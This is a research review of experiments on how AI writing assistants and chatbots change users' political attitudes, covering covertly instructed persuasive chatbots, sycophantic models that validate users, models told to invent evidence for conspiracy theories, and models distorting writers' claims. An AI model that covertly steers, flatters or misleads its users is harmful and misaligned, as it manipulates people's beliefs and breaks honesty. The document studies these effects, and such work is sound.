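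The logs fit these accounts. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. If the assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the person wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began with addiction would see more suggestions about it. Random assignment supports the broader finding that the assistants changed what people wrote about, but it doesn't show that the change of topic caused the change of attitude. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

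People may also have treated the suggestions as a sign of what other, better-informed people think. Some evidence supports this. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants the assistant agreed with called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it wasn't. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and added, "that's why I kinda started believing in it". But Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant, as people sometimes do with a human partner.

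The evidence best supports the view that taking part in the writing has an effect beyond that of reading, and that much of this added effect comes from a change in what people pay attention to. It doesn't show how much each process contributes. People who read the list saw all the arguments at once before they began writing, while the assistant's users saw them one at a time while composing a thought. The two groups therefore differed in attention as well as in what they wrote, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate the mechanisms.

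### Assistants that nobody set out to bias

Both teams made their assistants much more one-sided than a typical commercial product. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Each participant used an assistant for one essay and answered the survey soon afterwards, so neither team measured whether the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary. They also pointed out that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could make the influence larger. But the influence may not build up with repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert persuasion by a chatbot moved people about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

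Ordinary models have leanings. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models on realistic requests for writing help and found that all of them took a consistent stance on most issues, even when the request was neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise before Sweden's 2026 election, with six models and 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on aviation. The models' stances depended on the issue and on the kind of text requested. All six came closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. Users of these models would not have received advocacy nearly as steady as in the experiments, though they might have come closer to it on a particular issue.

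These leanings affect people's texts even when the user supplies the opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve or draft social media posts from human-written text and told them to preserve its voice and meaning. The models still tended to push the texts in a consistent direction, such as towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinions only partly predicted these effects. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but made people's posts about it less favourable.

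*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of student essays on self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. When asked to correct only the grammar, a version of Claude reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

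They also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an ordinary chatbot however they liked. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the others were. Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, some heavy users may have been undecided to begin with.

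*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the other direction. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, her notes or her full paragraph, and she could edit it until it reflected her opinion. Readers who weren't told which version was which judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and considerably more confident, when AI had helped. The two findings are compatible because Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to express, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users could leave it to answer an open question.

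The studies of ordinary assistants measured the texts and readers' impressions of them, but did not test whether the writers' own attitudes changed. If people infer their views from what they have written, a paragraph that overstates someone's opinion could gradually shift that opinion to match, but this remains a conjecture.

Even a slight bias could matter if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which each person's opinion is a mixture of her original view and her friends' posts, after an AI model has edited them. The weight λ on her original view measures how stubborn she is. The model pulls each post towards its own position, and *m* is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, then

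long-run shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × initial bias

where the initial bias is the average change that a single round of editing makes. With λ at 0.3 and *m* at 0.9, the network nearly doubles the bias. The reason is that people move towards the edited posts, write new posts from their new positions, and have those edited as well. In simulations on real networks, with 60% of users letting AI edit their posts, the shift in opinion on abortion reached 8.9 times the initial bias. The calculation assumes that readers respond to an edited post as they would to their friend's real opinion, so it shows how amplification could happen and not how much has occurred.

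### Switching away from a biased assistant

Competition improved the doctor's chatbots only because she could tell which one was better. In the experiments with biased assistants, most users thought the suggestions were fair, so they would have had no reason to look for another assistant. In the 2023 experiment, people were three times as likely to call the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant contradicted them as when it agreed with them. Complaints and cancellations would therefore be poor evidence of where a provider's model is biased. A user's decision to stay with such an assistant is also weak evidence that she accepts its influence, though it isn't necessarily a bad decision.

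Warnings might still help people choose, even if they don't stop attitudes from shifting. Participants in the experiments had no rival assistant to turn to, so some of those who were warned might have switched if they could. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did have an alternative, the paragraph they had written themselves. They left the AI version unedited 77% of the time and preferred it in 63% of cases, although most disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a notice saying that AI tends to do this. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

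Röttger and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains this, and suggest that people may accept the distortion in exchange for clearer writing. If so, the choice reveals a real preference. But people who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still miss the exaggeration in their own paragraph. In the main study, when writers preferred the AI version, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. The problem is also hard for a provider to fix without losing users. When Röttger and colleagues used their data to steer the models towards less distorted text, people accepted that text less often.

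Switching models may not help a user who does detect a slant. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across Swedish issues, while ChatGPT was more often neutral and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. Someone who left Claude for Gemini would therefore often get the same stance. A user who gave up AI assistants would avoid their suggestions while writing, but would still read what other people had written with them.

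## How far chatbot conversations change opinions, in experiments and in everyday use

Writing assistants influence people as they write down their own thoughts. A chatbot can do more, because it can ask someone why she holds a view, answer her objections and give evidence for its side. When a chatbot openly tries to change people's opinions on a political issue, about ten minutes of conversation typically shifts them by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But when researchers had a chatbot slip arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, those people's opinions hardly changed.

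### What makes a conversation persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on this subject, published in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models and 707 positions on political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

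Conversation persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about three points more. The gap was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small sample can easily miss a three-point difference, so the larger study deserves more weight here.

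Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, made more difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or why. A provider could plausibly make its model more influential while training it for some other purpose.

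Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Having a model imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference. Adding a reward model, a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the person's mind, worked better. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

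The researchers' instructions to the models also affected how much opinions moved. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Several techniques recommended by psychologists, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

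Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that remember their users, but a few survey answers contain much less information than a chatbot could learn from months of conversations. The experiments also did not test whether people trust a chatbot more after relying on it for months.

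The amount of information the model supplied mattered most. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. The psychologist Tom Stafford took this as good news. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argued that models change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, rather than by using magic words.

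But much of the evidence was wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate, but the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

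They also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed with it at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

People's choice of candidate is harder to shift than their view of a policy. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100. This effect is small compared with the ten points that models achieved on British policy issues, but larger than that of the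 average political advertisement.

The chatbots were more persuasive with people who opposed their candidate than with existing supporters, and when they discussed policy rather than personality. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 2,306 American participants and similar results from the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effects exceeded ten points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue voters had probably thought about less than they had about Trump.

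Lin and colleagues fact-checked the chatbots' statements and found that most were accurate, but that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. The researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A model can therefore mislead people more when it argues for one political side than for the other, even if nobody intends it to.

Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them warier, or more willing to listen to an argument they would normally have ignored. Either way, their situation differed from that of someone who asks a chatbot for information and gets a slanted answer.

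### Chatbots against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did.

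| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. Even so, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various human groups.

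Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to it, reread their old conversations and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were not reliably more persuasive than before.

The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, rather than from rhetorical skill that people lack.

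Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that get their facts wrong, which would limit those models' influence. This depends on people noticing the errors, and in these conversations they mostly didn't. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. People may eventually hear that a model has a poor reputation, but they are unlikely to detect its inaccuracy from the conversation itself. The doctor in Collina and colleagues' theory would face a similar problem if she could not tell which company's chatbot is more accurate.

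The fourth study tested whether the AI could change what people do. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. People who talked to them gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, while people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour in another set of experiments, but warned that changes in attitudes and actions don't always go together. Giving away part of a bonus one has just earned is also fairly easy.

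### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the change in opinion faded within a month of the conversations. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, until September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation study, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous than the control group when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

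A shift of two points after most of a year is still notable for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but it is too small to suggest that one such conversation gives most people a new outlook. Someone who chose a chatbot many months after the conversation would be judging it with opinions close to her old ones. But people use the same chatbot repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether regular conversations of this kind would sustain the effect or increase it.

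### Eight weeks of everyday use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Everyone then spent four weeks getting used to the service with tasks such as planning trips.

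The researchers next divided 3,160 people at random. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same service without these instructions. The final survey included one chatbot conversation. The researchers assigned 632 people from the second group to a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, and everyone else to a chat about autumn. About 81% of each group took the survey.

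The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs, taxes or automation. It could raise the topic at most once in a conversation and had to make its case in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have settled views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported versions of it, and it is easy to connect to everyday worries about money. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

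The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about half a point. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, and the covert arguments by one point, too little to distinguish from no change.

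### Why the covert arguments did so little

This is partly because the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested topics on everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income appeared in just 3.4% of the group's conversations.

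But rarity explains only some of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions changed attitudes only through those arguments, one can estimate the effect on the people they reached by dividing the average effect by that share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the average across the whole group, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

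The covert chatbot also said much less about basic income. In a typical conversation where it raised the subject, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If people are persuaded mostly by information, one or two sentences in the middle of a discussion about household bills should have little effect.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those the arguments reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Membership in this group depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with other experiments,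 which found that such effects fade.

Secrecy was not the main obstacle. In a pilot study on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to tell some of them that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine. The pilot was not preregistered, but it suggests that a hidden slant can work reasonably well when the user raises the subject.

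### Do users choose whether to be persuaded?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because chatbots "cannot force users into overt persuasion". A provider that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot bring up politics more often or argue harder. Users would then be more likely to notice and leave, and regulators could act more easily. On this reasoning, users largely choose whether to be persuaded, through what they talk about and which chatbot they keep using.

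Most people don't discuss politics with chatbots very much. Questions about abortion made up 0.04% of conversations on the researchers' service, and questions about immigration made up 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during a week in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

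People who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased and to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. This small commercial cost gives providers more reason to avoid manipulation than the results of the experiments on writing assistants, where few people noticed the bias.

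People didn't act on what they said about leaving. They sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service as much. But the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so their continued use is weak evidence of what they would have done with a free choice.

The claim that users choose also confuses choosing a subject with choosing which arguments to hear. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her 13-year-old should have a social media account, and it gives her only the arguments for one side. She chose the subject but not the one-sided answer, and she may not realise that it is one-sided. The pilot study came close to this situation, and attitudes there moved about five times as far as in the eight-week experiment. Conversations on such subjects are not always rare either. In the same figures from Anthropic, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched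 on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense.

### The case for doubting the experiments

Other writers doubt that AI persuasion matters much outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can change minds, but argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs a campaign between $48 and $75 for each voter it wins over, including the cost of reaching them, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but not dramatic.

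Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of chatbot persuasion in the 2026 midterms and found almost none. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. Covert influence operations that Russia, China and Iran ran with ChatGPT also failed to reach real audiences, according to OpenAI's first report on them. Tadepalli calls persuasion in laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and trust the AI as a source from the start.

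The low reply rate is more convincing than the election evidence Tadepalli also cites, because it measures whether people reply, a step the experiments skip. Tadepalli points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since many things affect an election and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation.

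That step matters less to the companies whose chatbots people already use. A campaign's chatbot has to interrupt strangers, whereas people bring their own questions to ChatGPT or Claude and often trust the answers enough to act on them. For these companies, the eight-week experiment is a better test than the midterms. The effect it found was still very small, so the sceptics are probably right that a provider could not quietly win its users over to a policy by dropping hints.

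A small effect could still change many votes. Rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions, so some of their influence cancels out, but a single model can push everyone who uses it the same way. If a provider had ten million voters among its users, a shift of one percentage point would change 100,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election, though they would expect a smaller effect on an issue where people have firmer views. The calculation also relies on an estimated effect that may really be zero.

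Stafford partly answers this worry by arguing that anyone a model persuades in one direction will probably meet arguments in the other. This is a good reason for optimism about elections, where each side has plenty of money and motivation to reply. It is a weaker reason where several major models lean the same way, as Bruinsma and colleagues found on Swedish issues, and no one is campaigning against them.

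Deliberate persuasion, even when covert, has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by asking the same questions over time and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues note that a broad attempt to move users to the left or right would change answers on many topics and be easier to catch.

### Attitudes, values and the choice of a model

Opinions about basic income may be a poor guide to slower changes in what people value. The covert chatbot had few chances to mention the policy, but a chatbot's tone, its readiness to agree, and its assumptions about what makes a good life or a good answer can appear in almost any conversation. A user who rarely discusses politics could still learn, over many months, to expect a certain amount of candour without ever raising the subject.

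This is a reason to be careful about generalising from the eight-week experiment, but it isn't evidence that such changes happen. The experiment's weekly surveys found no clear sign that the effect on attitudes grew with time. Anyone who thinks small influences on values accumulate over years needs to explain why those influences would grow when this effect showed no clear growth, and would need a much longer study to show that they do.

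Apart from the donations and political actions, the researchers in these experiments measured only people's attitudes. None of them gave participants a choice between rival providers after persuading them, so the experiments don't show whether persuasion changes which model people choose.

The eight-week experiment comes closest to addressing the question. In the first four weeks, before the covert arguments about basic income began, participants' average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and their rating of the experience rose by a similar amount. People may come to like a chatbot by using it, but without a comparison group the reason for these increases is uncertain. The covert arguments later made participants a little less willing to stay, but those arguments almost always opposed what the user already believed. A chatbot that pushed people further in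 the direction they already leaned might not annoy them at all.

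## How choosing a model and being changed by it reinforce each other

A model may change a user's views, and her new views may then affect which model she chooses next. If this happens, her continuing to choose the same model is weak evidence that it suited her to begin with. Experiments support several of these steps, but none has followed the same people through all of them.

### A small worked example

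This illustration uses invented numbers. Views on some question run from 0 to 1. One AI model stands at 0 and another at 1. A user at 0.45 prefers the nearer one, so she would choose the model at 0. But her new phone comes with the model at 1, and she doesn't bother to change it. Each period of use moves her a fraction *r* of the remaining distance towards it:

position after *t* periods = 1 − 0.55 × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

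If *r* is 0.05, she is at 0.478 after one period and 0.504 after two. She is then closer to the model at 1 and will keep it even if her phone offers both. If *r* is 0.002, she needs 48 periods to pass the midpoint. If the phone had come with the model at 0, that model would have moved her toward 0, and she would have kept it just as freely. Economists call this path dependence, because where she ends up depends on which model she happened to use first.

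People also drift back towards their old opinions. Suppose that each period undoes a fraction *d* of the distance she has moved from 0.45. If she is at *x*, she then moves by

*r*(1 − *x*) − *d*(*x* − 0.45)

and she settles where the two pulls balance, at

*x* = (*r* + 0.45*d*) / (*r* + *d*)

This is above 0.5 only if *r* is more than one tenth of *d*, because the model's pull acts over ten times the distance at the midpoint, where she is 0.5 away from the model and 0.05 away from her old view.

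| Pull of the model (*r*) | Pull of her old view (*d*) | Where she settles | Periods until she prefers the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.49 | Never |
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 66 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.455 | Never |

How long an influence lasts therefore matters as much as how strong it is. Halving *d* does as much to bring about the switch as doubling *r*. A break from the model can also undo the switch. In the second row, four periods without the model would take her back below 0.5.

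If the effects faded at the rate seen in the persuasion experiments, *d* would be about 0.6 a month, so *r* would have to exceed 0.06. A typical openly persuasive conversation would move our user about ten of the 55 points between her and the model, which gives an *r* of about 0.18. One such conversation a month could therefore take her past the midpoint if each worked as well as the first. Eight weeks of the covert arguments about basic income would have left her well short of it. These calculations are based on a steady rate of fading, but the measured effects faded quickly at first and more slowly later.

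The example also assumes that she chooses only by closeness of views, and not by price or skill at coding.

### Models that pull and models that echo

The model in the example pulls users towards its own position, so users who began far apart end up close together. A model can also echo users, by adopting whatever position each one already holds and supplying arguments for it. Users who disagreed then stay apart or move further apart, because each becomes more confident in what they already thought.

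Pulling users toward a model's views is harder to sustain in a competitive market, because the model has to disagree with many of them before their views change. The covertly persuasive chatbot lost a little goodwill by disagreeing. The provider therefore needs to be the default option, offer a better product or hide the slant well to keep users until their views have moved. An echoing model needs none of these if people like agreement from the start.

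There is good evidence that people change when a chatbot echoes their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their views on a subject such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while the challenging chatbot had the opposite effect.

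The chatbot's one-sided facts explained the change in people's attitudes, while its validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation. If these effects are separate, a provider could keep the pleasant tone and still give both sides.

Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect users from an AI that echoes their views. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an idealised reasoner can spiral into false confidence. The reasoner shares a hunch, the AI affirms it, and she returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms.

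### Whether people choose models that agree with them

Many people prefer a model that takes their side. In one of the experiments in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance, but a large minority did not. Those who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the questioning chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

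In politics, the choice can be more lopsided. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked news headlines, one using left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones. In their second experiment, 293 Americans chose between the bots after seeing examples of each one's outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. But 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so people probably had reasons besides political agreement, perhaps including the outlets' reputations.

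A chatbot's politics had more effect on whether people chose it than on how much it influenced them. In the first experiment, everyone used both bots, and trust in the headlines shifted by similar amounts whether or not the bot shared the user's politics. This makes the case of the unwanted default more plausible, since a model can influence a user who doesn't agree with it. Even when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

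People who use only one model also rate it more highly if it is agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

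In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users found a deliberately objective chatbot less respectful than an ordinary one. The objective chatbot also appeared more likely to lower users' confidence in their opinions, although that result was less certain.

However, some studies suggest that people dislike too much agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant compared an endlessly agreeable AI to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and 13 participants appreciated being challenged. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as users like.

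*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how agreeable an ordinary chatbot can be. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule (the numbers were all even) from examples that a chatbot supplied. An unmodified GPT model performed no differently from one told to confirm the user's guess. People shown random even numbers found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used the unmodified model.

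A user might resist this loop if she could recognise a biased model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people found a model less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise when researchers warned them that it was politically biased. But people are often suspicious of the wrong model. Rathje and colleagues found that participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so without a warning they would be on guard against the model that might have loosened their views.

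### Trust in a model that has misled someone

People can also come to trust a model that has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

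The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when the model argued against it, belief fell by 12.1 points. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and had similar results.

Participants in these two experiments rated the model that promoted the conspiracy more favorably than the debunking model in several ways. In the first experiment, they rated it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model. They found its arguments better and its manner more collaborative, and considered the two models about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI in general rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. They gave these ratings before the researchers told them the model had misled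 them.

One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they already half believed, so the promoting model affirmed their judgement while the debunking model had to challenge it. If so, the result is partly another example of people liking agreement. The result may also depend on which AI model people talk to, because Costello and colleagues report slightly higher overall ratings for debunking when they pool all four experiments.

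Trust matters to the loop because it makes people easier to persuade. Participants who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs further in both directions. A model that misleads someone and gains her trust could therefore mislead her more easily next time. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than occasional users, the opposite of what we would expect if use steadily made people more persuadable. Frequent users may have learned to be careful, or they may have differed from occasional users to begin with.

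The effect was fairly easy to reduce. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy at all. When it did, it could still mislead people by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion.

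Corrections worked even better. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start. Correcting such beliefs can keep them from lasting long enough to affect a user's next choice of model, but in ordinary use a misled user may never be corrected.

The fourth experiment compared newer models with their normal safeguards in place. When told to promote a conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Competition can therefore offer users a model that resists instructions to mislead them, but the ratings in the first two experiments suggest that some users might enjoy such a model less.

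### Defaults, memory and the cost of leaving

In the worked example, the default mattered because the user stayed with it for at least two periods. But people who pay for AI don't seem very loyal to their provider. Mark Egan and three other economists studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that the four companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Customers were more likely to switch around major model releases, which suggests that many wanted a more capable model rather than one with different values.

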